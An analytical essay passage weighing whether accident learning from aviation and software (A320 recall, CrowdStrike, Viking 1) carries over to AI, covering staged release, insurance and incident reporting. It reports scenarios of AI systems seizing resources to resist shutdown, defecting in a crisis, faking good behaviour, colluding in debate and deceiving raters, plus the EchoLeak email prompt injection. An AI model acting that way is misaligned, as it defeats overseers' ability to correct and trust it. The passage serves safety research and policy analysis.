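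Some aircraft were harder to fix. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. A day later, Reuters (2025), in *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say*, reported that the number was lower but did not specify it. As Ladkin (2025) understood it in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, computers on older aircraft could not accept a download, so mechanics had to replace the whole computer to change its software.

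Identifying the aircraft with the flaw also took some work. American Airlines first counted about 340, then lowered this to 209 after Airbus clarified the details, according to ch-aviation (2025). By Saturday 29 November, the airline had only four left to correct, WHYY's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft* (2025) reported.

Unlike de Havilland with the Comet, Airbus could go back to an earlier design, so it did not need to understand the flaw fully before removing it. In July 2026, the European regulator EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check, but he acknowledges that this is a guess. Airbus's own explanation, intense solar radiation, is also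 doubtful. No solar particle storm was under way on 30 October, so SIDC thinks a cosmic ray was more likely.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, and it doesn't need mechanics to do so. But reverting also loses the new version's improvements. When the A320 went back, it lost the extra protection that L104 was supposed to provide.

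### How far the A320 case met the five conditions

Four of the five conditions for accident learning clearly held:

- **The loss was bounded.** One aircraft dropped briefly, and everyone on board survived.
- **Evidence survived.** The aircraft landed, so investigators had the flight recorders and the computers themselves. This was far better evidence than the first Comet inquiry had, even though it did not settle the cause.
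- **The design stayed fixed.** Airbus could study the failure before another software version replaced L104.
- **The correction reached nearly every aircraft.** Regulators could stop any uncorrected aircraft from flying, and airlines knew which aircraft they owned.

The remaining condition, that failures are staggered, held partly by luck. A single cosmic ray strikes one aircraft, so failures from this cause should normally come one at a time. But on 11 November, 12 days after the JetBlue incident and 17 days before the correction, a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, which SIDC describes as the highest in almost 20 years. All aircraft with L104 flying through the affected regions faced the higher risk at the same time.

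SIDC mentions no further A320 incident during the storm. There may have been none because the storm added little risk. If such faults increase in proportion to radiation, five hours at ten times the normal level is roughly equivalent to two days of ordinary flying, and the flaw had caused only one known incident. A much stronger storm, like the one SIDC describes from February 1956, could have been more dangerous, and it could have come during the month Airbus needed to find the flaw and order a correction.

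### What the view assumes

The optimistic view is right only if triggers reach copies separately, the first harm is limited and someone notices it, and the operator can replace every copy. All three conditions were roughly true of the A320 but may not be true of an AI model.

If a shared trigger makes many copies fail at about the same time, there could be no time to use the lesson from one failure to prevent the others. Supporters can reasonably answer that most users ask different things at different times, so ordinary mistakes will tend to appear separately. That answer is weaker when many copies read the same sources or depend on the same tool.

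The first harm may also be much worse than it was on Flight 1230. Boeing's 737 MAX had faulty flight-control software that pushed the nose down, and regulators grounded it worldwide only after fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, according to CTV News's report on the A320.

A mild failure is useful only if someone recognises it as a warning. Injured passengers made the JetBlue failure hard to ignore, but there may have been earlier signs. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports a lawsuit alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault when control switched from one ELAC to the other. The official investigation has not confirmed this claim. AI failures can be much easier to miss. If a model gives slightly wrong tax advice, thousands of people may follow it before a tax office finds the first error.

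### Why nobody can recall open weights

Replacing every copy is practical when one company runs them all, but some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version, but they cannot make people install it, and they often do not know who has the old one. Deleting the original download does not remove the copies people already have, and they can pass those on. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, and Meta had no way to recover every copy.

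Even a small uncorrected share can keep causing failures. Suppose people run a million copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and replace 90 percent of them with a corrected version. The remaining 100,000 copies will still fail about ten times a day for as long as people use them. If attackers can trigger the flaw deliberately, they may learn how from the announcement of the correction. Users who have fine-tuned their copies may also keep the old version to avoid repeating that work.

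Aviation regulators can deal with reluctant owners because every airliner is registered and regulators can ground it. No regulator has a comparable register of everyone running a particular set of weights. Companies that host open models can replace a version for all their customers, but they can't replace the copies on private machines.

Open weights make failures easier to investigate because anyone who has them can rerun a failure on an exact copy, whereas outsiders studying a closed model depend on its developer for access. Publishing the weights may therefore help more people find a flaw, but it may also make it impossible to remove that flaw from every copy.

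### Whether rapid replacement helps or hurts

One objection to the optimistic view is that developers often replace a model within months, so by the time investigators understand a failure, most people may be using a different model. Supporters reply that replacement also removes old flaws. A model can do no more harm once nobody runs it, whereas an airliner with a design flaw may fly for decades.

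Developers can also keep a retired model available for study. Stored weights do not degrade, so a developer that also keeps the instructions, tools and logs can rerun a failure years later. The objection still holds if the developer deletes the weights or loses the logs.

The harder problem is that a new version can bring new flaws, and rare ones take time to appear. Suppose a flaw makes each copy fail once in 100 million days. Among a million copies, the first failure would take 100 days on average. If the company replaces the model after 90 days, there is about a 41 percent chance that the flaw won't have caused any failures by then. In that case, a next version without the flaw removes it before it does any harm. If the next version still has the flaw, the time spent on both versions counts towards the first failure.

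But if each version adds rare flaws as fast as it removes old ones, replacing the model won't make it safer, and the company will always be running a model whose rare failures nobody has seen. L104 was itself an update meant to improve safety, and Airbus corrected its flaw by returning to older software.

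## The view that simultaneous failure defeats accident learning

Airbus took about a month to find and remove the L104 flaw, and a strong solar storm during that month caused no known accident. Some AI researchers, however, expect that a failure will eventually reach many AI systems before anyone has a correction, and they think nobody will be able to make one afterwards. Three arguments support this view. They rest on different assumptions, so refuting one may not refute the others.

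### Dependence that society cannot reverse

In 2019 Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a future in which learning from accidents works for years. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law-enforcement system seizes resources to stop people from shutting it down. People deal with each failure and carry on, but they come to depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if much of it failed together.

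Christiano thinks the systems' incentives change at that point because of how they are trained. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. One of these might be to do whatever gains the system more control over money, institutions or machines. Such a system would score as well as one that simply does its job, because doing the job well gets people to rely on it. More rigorous tests for good behaviour may not separate the two, since passing them is also a way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he finds it plausible that it would by default.

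While people can still recover from failures, a system that breaks the rules loses its influence because they catch it and replace it. Once a large enough failure would leave nobody able to take back control, the same system, with the same goal, can gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. Christiano expects systems to stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible. A few systems would fail in response to the shock, which would disrupt the conditions in which others work and make them fail too.

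If he is right, a good accident record is weak evidence of safety, because the dangerous systems would have behaved well throughout. He adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized failure as a warning. Littlewood had a similar worry about hardware, that engineers can remove most isolated failures and leave the shared cause untouched.

The argument does not require identical copies. Different systems could fail at about the same time because the same change in circumstances affects them all. Identical copies would make this more likely, since systems with the same weights tend to respond alike to the same situation, even without communicating.

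One reader objected that the most influential systems would lose the most in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make it likely, because the leaders would need some way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan. Another reader replied that loose coordination can be enough, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves in the same period. A system might also expect people to take back its influence eventually, which would make waiting risky. The first reader thought coordination looked difficult among systems as powerful as today's companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

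This objection weakens the argument about incentives much more than the argument about dependence. If hospitals, banks and power companies cannot work without AI, a shock that takes many of their systems outside familiar conditions could do enormous damage even if no system seeks influence. Another critic complained that Christiano never distinguishes shocks that society could recover from from those it could not. The complaint is fair, and some of the missing evidence can be gathered. For example, a bank can find out whether it can process payments for a week with its AI switched off. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe.

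### Means of correction that fail

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that humanity will get only one real attempt at making artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly more intelligent than people, safe. He agrees with the common reply that developers will make many small mistakes on the way and learn from them, but he calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that the whole undertaking is repeatable. The founders of a shoe company can try one design after another, but they normally get one chance to make the company succeed, because the money eventually runs out.

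His example of a failed correction is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. The engineers knew nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. The lander worked for six years. In November 1982, controllers sent new software to change how its deteriorating battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction to the update. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

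A company that runs an AI model on its own servers seems better placed because it can go back to the previous version, though it still needs monitoring that shows something is wrong, tools for replacing the model, and people who can judge which version is safe. If copies of the model read the logs, write the correction and approve its release, a shared flaw could cause a failure, keep the copies reading the logs from noticing it, and remain after the repair. Ghanem's formula for one AI checking another's work applies to corrections as well as to the original software. A company can avoid the Viking problem only if at least one way of correcting the model doesn't depend on the model.

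Yudkowsky uses another spacecraft to question how far lessons carry over. NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, drawing on earlier probes, ground tests and well-understood physics. NASA lost contact with the craft three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced such a long leak in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the step to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space. He argues that developers can experiment safely only on AI too weak to kill everyone, which makes the experiments unlike the case that matters. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

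Several researchers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay accept that some attempts must not fail, but think earlier work helps more than he claims. Sam Marks describes a series of capability levels, each with some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe. Developers can lower that probability by preparing with weaker systems. The reduction depends on how much time they have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. As another commenter pointed out, the disagreement is therefore about how much preparation helps. Spacecraft failures such as Mars Observer are evidence that good preparation can fall short, but they cannot settle the disagreement because they don't establish how often this happens.

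A third commenter distinguishes two properties combined in the phrase "first critical try". An attempt is a first try to the extent that it differs from earlier ones, and it is critical if failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests can make it less of a first try, while monitoring and backups can make it less critical. He is still pessimistic because he expects several such attempts as each generation of AI helps to build the next. With only two, each with an independent one in three chance of failure, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 percent. He adds that, unlike a rocket, a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

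### Faults that nobody sees

In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this works for AI, people will probably fix the problems and survive. He concludes that most of the risk of catastrophe lies in the cases where it does not work, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish how large the risk is. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that trial and error works. Say the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent if it does and 50 percent if it does not. The total risk is

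0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

About 85 percent of that comes from the cases where trial and error fails, even though it usually works. Wentworth himself makes a separate claim, based on his examples of how the process fails. He thinks that relying on trial and error to align highly capable AI will fail with a probability close to 1.

In the simplest example, a manager rewards software developers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The developers make their programs fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, does something similar. People rate a model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This corrects the faults that raters notice, but it also favours faults that look like good work. In one experiment, an AI learned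 to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grasped the ball.

Other faults stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage it did to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use. A laboratory trial would not have revealed it. Wentworth also imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, but it is easy to turn into a bomb, and the AI never mentions this because nobody asks.

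Failures spread over years can deprive investigators of warning just as simultaneous ones do, if they stay hidden. Leaded petrol, for example, had the same fault in every tank and did its hidden damage gradually.

In the comments, one critic argued that trial and error can partly work. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and a little more useful feedback might turn failure into success. Wentworth replied that such borderline cases are rare, and that because companies already fix the problems customers and engineers notice, more work of the same kind by safety researchers would seldom make the difference. The Comet suggests otherwise, since BOAC had a strong commercial reason to find the flaw, but a government laboratory was needed to find it.

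*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that the alternative to trial and error, working out the answer by reasoning alone, has a poor record because errors build up in a long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against the world. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it accepts it fully. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

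### Why coinciding failures need not be irreversible

Wentworth had named a sudden jump in AI capability as one well-known reason why trial and error might fail. A commenter suggested that the real problem was irreversible catastrophe, because slower progress gives developers more attempts, but they can still run out before they find a solution. Wentworth agreed. Similarly, whether copies fail together is a separate question from whether the failure is permanent.

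In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world within hours. The computers shared a flaw and a trigger, and most of their owners had no warning. Yet technicians got the machines working again, and the company found the cause and changed how it released updates. People still learned from the accident, although it did far more damage than it would have if one computer had crashed first.

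By contrast, the loss of Viking 1 was permanent but affected only one lander, and engineers could use what they learned on later spacecraft. Mars Observer was also beyond repair, but in 1996 NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor with versions of several of the lost instruments, and that mission succeeded.

For AI systems that can each do only limited harm, accident learning therefore ends only when a failure is so widespread and so lasting that nobody can still apply the lesson. If copies fail together but people can recover, they can investigate and correct the model before using it again. If a failure is permanent but local, the operators of other copies can learn from it. Christiano's argument includes both simultaneous failure and lasting damage. Evidence that copies fail together supports only the first, although the two are connected because the more systems fail at once, the fewer remain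 to help with the repair.

A single AI powerful enough to permanently harm the whole world would be an exception, since it could do so without any other system failing. Yudkowsky is most concerned about this case.

People might learn enough from earlier accidents to prevent even a widespread and permanent failure. The strong conclusion therefore also requires that small failures reveal too little about the large one, whether because the dangerous systems have been behaving well, the faults are hidden, or the conditions are too different.

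A weaker conclusion needs none of this: when many copies fail together, the harm is greater but the lesson is no bigger.

### Why insurers fear losses that coincide

Insurance also works best when losses come separately. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total usually strays from its average, is

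√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)

or about 10 claims. An insurer with $130 million available would very rarely run short.

If c is the correlation between policies and n is their number, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)c). The expression under the root is the same one that reduced the evidence from a million correlated runs. Even when c is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 100 claims, as large as the expected total. In the extreme case, a single event triggers every policy at once, on average once a century. The insurer then pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the event. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the claims record before the event contains no sign of the risk.

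Insurers call this accumulation risk. Aon, a large insurance broker, has similarly said that the industry could bear a single AI loss of about $400 million, but not thousands of losses from one cause.

Since 2025, insurers have been asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes wording from the Insurance Services Office, effective from January 2026, that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for harm to others. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such exclusion forms.

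Insurers have another motive for excluding AI losses besides fear of mass failure. Many existing policies cover losses from AI without mentioning it, so insurers carry a risk they have never priced. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026. An exclusion removes that exposure whether or not the losses would happen together.

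Policies written specifically for AI are a clearer sign of what insurers fear. They commonly exclude large-scale outages at the company supplying the model, and they currently cap cover at $50 million or less. The largest customers would need ten to a hundred times as much. Excluding failures of the underlying model also means someone must decide whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

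Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents that the report compares with rival standards. They disclose this. Other co-authors work for insurers, Aon, OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of them would benefit if customers thought AI was risky enough to insure and safe enough to use. Their prediction that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 therefore deserves more caution than their account of exclusions, which others can check against the filings.

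Their list of possible causes is useful because it goes well beyond faults in a model:

| Source of the risk | How losses could coincide |
|---|---|
| Model providers | A flaw in one model reaches every application built on it |
| Cloud companies | An outage stops many agents at once; three companies supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that agents use |
| Shared applications and tools | A weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce could have exposed customer data through all of its agents |
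| Weaknesses common to the technology | A hidden instruction spreads from one agent to another |
| Interactions between agents | Agents react to each other, as trading programs do in a flash crash |
| Courts and legislatures | One ruling widens liability for many companies |

The legal case is unique to insurance. A single ruling could make insurers liable for a thousand accidents, even if those accidents had separate causes and happened in different years.

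Trout and colleagues also distinguish very large losses from losses that nobody could compensate. They expect private insurers to cope, under strain, with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses they would rely on governments, as the American nuclear industry does. Its insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident and the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, with the government as backstop. Trout and colleagues accept that human extinction cannot be insured.

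### How much depends on three companies

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of AI deployments. The number comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elsewhere in their report, Trout and colleagues give the same number as the three companies' share of the market for connecting business software to AI models. Market share does not measure deployments, because one customer may run many more agents than another. The report also says that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on these three providers. The figure is good evidence that the market is concentrated, but it is too rough to estimate how many agents could fail together.

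A flaw in one model could not reach the whole 80 percent. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have about 27 percent, and each sells several families of models. Trout and colleagues say this variety offers protection because different families fail in different ways. They add that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Companies also patch quickly and rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses. When Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks that could work across the whole technology, but none had caused a major loss.

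These protections work much better against some failures than others. If a provider goes offline, its customers' software can switch to the backup automatically, as long as the other providers can handle the extra demand. If a model starts giving plausible but wrong answers, nothing prompts the software to switch. The backup may also have the same weakness, since some attacks work on models from several companies and different models make some of the same mistakes. Fast patching removes a known flaw sooner, but it doesn't help customers whose agents all encounter the trigger in the hour before the patch.

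## The view that the method survives if exposure is limited and failures are investigated

A company cannot promise to patch every flaw before its agents encounter the conditions that trigger it, but it can decide beforehand how many agents are at risk and how much damage each could do. Many safety engineers and incident researchers therefore think people can still learn from AI accidents if someone deliberately creates the conditions that aviation got partly by chance. Small differences in the metal happened to spread the Comet failures out over time, whereas an AI developer has to spread failures out by releasing new versions slowly. It also has to decide in advance to keep the evidence.

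In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) bases this position on system safety, a branch of engineering that dates from the 1950s, when aircraft and rockets became too complex for older methods. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system of machines, operators, managers and regulators. Dobbe adapts seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. One is that developers should assume their AI will fail and show that they know how to prevent harm when it does, instead of pointing to good test results.

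His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The immediate causes of the two crashes were faulty sensors and badly designed software. The US House of Representatives also found that Boeing had given in to financial pressure to compete with Airbus, misjudged how pilots would perform, concealed problems and had too much influence over its own oversight. An AI company under similar pressure could go back to an older version of its system and still build the same kind of flaw into the next one.

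### Limits that cover the whole fleet

The most direct way to limit a loss, whatever triggers it, is to restrict what the copies can do. Suppose 100,000 agents pay bills, and each can pay up to $1,000 without approval. If one fake invoice fools them all, the company could lose $100 million. If the payment system freezes every agent once suspicious payments total $1 million, the loss is about $1 million plus whatever goes out before the freeze takes effect. Unlike a limit on each agent, a limit on the total protects the company just as well when the fleet grows.

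Such a limit has to be in the payment system rather than the model, because the flaw that lets the agents be fooled might also disable a limit in the model. The limit also has to apply to something countable, such as the total amount paid, and bad medical advice has no comparable running total.

How fast people can stop the copies matters too. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI set up afterwards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated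 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

The two steps together could take an hour. Few accident investigators have worked that fast, but a million copies each taking one action a minute would take 60 million actions in that time. Monitoring therefore works best with a limit that takes effect automatically.

### Staged release and the rule of three

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens its use only if no fault appears. This can prevent most of the failures that a full release would cause. If a new version fails once in 100,000 conversations and the company handles a billion a day, releasing it to everyone would cause about 10,000 failures on the first day. Releasing it to one user in a thousand would cause about ten, which is enough for someone to notice the problem and go back to the old version.

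A trial without failures is harder to interpret. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5 percent when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which says that after n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

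| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A trial of 100,000 conversations with no failures is thus compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day after full release. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the trial cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need to include everyone's conversations for three full days, which would amount to full release.

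The table's figures also hold only if the conversations are independent. If the 100,000 conversations cover only 1,000 situations, and every copy always does the same thing in a given situation, the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or three million failures a day.

Triggers that arrive later are a more basic problem. Suppose an outside event, such as a change to a popular website, would make every copy fail at once. The sample size is then the number of days in the trial, however many users or conversations it includes, because they all share the same two weeks. After 14 clean days, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/14 a day, so the trial is compatible with a mass failure about every five days. To rule out a rate above one per decade, the company would need 30 years without a mass failure. Testers can simulate some of these events, but only the ones they think of.

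Some faults also depend on how many copies are running. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. Staged testing can still mislead when a fault spreads between copies. Suppose only the new version can catch the fault, and at full release each failing copy would pass it to four others. When a tenth of copies run the new version, most of a failing copy's contacts are immune, so it passes the fault to only 0.4 others on average and every outbreak dies out. Outbreaks start to grow once the new version's share passes 25 percent.

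A company that only counted failures could easily miss this. If it also recorded how many other copies each failure affected, it could infer that full release would be dangerous from the average of 0.4 at a tenth of the fleet.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure was so large partly because the company released one kind of update in stages but not another. Its security program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Customers could hold back new versions of the program, and many ran an older one for safety. But CrowdStrike sent small files describing new kinds of attack to every machine at once, because a customer without the latest file might be exposed to the latest attack.

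At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made the program check 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Some of the computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

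The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did little for the others. Many of those crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Getting most of them working took about a week. A fast rollback can therefore limit how far a failure spreads, but it repairs only those affected machines that can still receive it.

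CrowdStrike tested this type of file in March and released four of them over the following weeks without trouble, but none of the four used the 21st piece of data. Even if they had been fair samples, four successes would rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent. The program that checked each file before release was also designed for 21 pieces of data, so it approved the later file that used the 21st.

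Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages too, starting with a small group of machines, and let customers choose when to receive them. It also corrected the checking program and made Falcon check that data exists before reading it. Staging would almost certainly have worked here, because the fault crashed computers immediately and obviously. If one machine in a thousand had received the file first, about 8,500 would have crashed. But staging also means that most customers now wait longer for protection against new attacks.

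AI companies can make the same mistake if they release new weights in stages but change other things for everyone at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a May 2025 change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A developer can stage changes to its own instructions and tools as carefully as changes to its models, but it cannot control when the websites its agents read will change.

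### What variety buys and what it costs

Staging limits how many copies run a new version at first, but eventually they all do. An operator that wants lasting protection can divide its work between different models. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance per year of a failure that stops all its copies. An operator with one model has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If it splits the work equally between two models that fail independently, it has an 18 percent chance of losing half and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but accidents are more frequent and usually smaller.

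Dividing the work equally between two different models helps people learn from accidents, because when one model fails, half of the operator's systems still work while people investigate. But the operator must test, monitor and correct two models, and a lesson from one may be useless for the other. Each model also gets half as much use, so its rare flaws take twice as long to appear.

Variety among safeguards works differently, because harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together, in which case the single safeguard would be safer.

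They then examine seven methods for making AI behave as people intend. Three are cheap and fit easily into current training: RLHF, its variant with AI raters, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Two would cost somewhat more or are less developed. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. The remaining two would be expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one.

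Dung and Mai examine which of seven conditions might cause each method to fail. They conclude that the three cheap methods share almost all of their weaknesses. RLHF could fail once a model becomes far more capable than the people rating it, and the other two could fail if ability jumps suddenly from one model to the next. All three could also fail if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Every method except Scientist AI could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

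Debate and representation engineering look more complementary. Debate might expose a deceptive model, but the debaters could collude. Representation engineering isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail on a model that became deceptive early on. Dung and Mai therefore want to see the two combined, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

Their argument for variety holds even when the different safeguard is unreliable. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 80 percent of the time in an unusual condition that occurs 5 percent of the time. All three fail together about 2.6 percent of the time. Now suppose one is replaced with a safeguard that fails 20 percent of the time in all conditions. The replacement fails about four times as often as the original, but the chance that all three fail together drops to about 0.6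 percent.

Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory and base it on their reading of the literature. They list a condition if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 2 percent or 90 percent, so the list doesn't contain the numbers a calculation like this needs. Two methods with the same weakness may also fail on different occasions.

Dung and Mai also doubt that companies afraid of falling behind would adopt the two expensive methods, which they expect to produce less capable systems or require too much human work. They suggest public funding. They also point out that a developer can keep a dissimilar method in reserve in case the usual one starts to fail, which would cost less than running both.

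### Recorders, investigators and directives

Limits and variety give people more time to respond, but somebody still has to find out what went wrong. Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash, and many countries have an investigating body independent of the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause, and the FAA decides what airlines and manufacturers must do about it. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an investigation, so that people can admit mistakes without the investigators assigning blame. Regulators can also issue binding directives, as they did for the A320.

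The AI Incident Database was an attempt to bring some of this to AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) study the 962 incidents it contained in March 2025 and accept that it has fallen short of its original aim. The database has no investigators, so volunteers and editors collect public reports, mostly news stories, which seldom include enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. In 2023 the editors began recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have one.

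One case in their paper suggests that the aviation method can work for AI when investigators have the necessary powers. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher named Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the company's culture. He could do so because public bodies had investigated the crash as a transport accident and published detailed reports. Most AI incidents have no equivalent investigations or reports.

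Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators would need. They want developers to keep three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of each part of the system, including the model's written reasoning, with times and version numbers.
- **System documentation and access:** how the developer trained the model, what it changed in each version, and in serious cases access to the model itself.
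- **Tool information:** which tools the agent used, what it asked them to do, what they returned, and any errors.

With all of this, investigators could rerun a failure on an exact copy. Without it they often have to guess, as Ezell and colleagues illustrate with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might then reveal private data even if the user did nothing. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft corrected it, but outsiders cannot tell from what they published whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations may call for different corrections, so outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft's was sufficient. Insurers would need the same records to settle claims.

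Investigators have to treat the written reasoning with care, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Storage is a larger problem. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a model gives wrong tax advice in April and the tax office notices in December, the logs may already have been deleted. Keeping everything for years would help investigators but would also expose private conversations to theft and misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default period, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

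### What the law requires companies to report

Legislators have started to require reports, though mainly of serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
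| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a leading model, or from theft or alteration of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that evades its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

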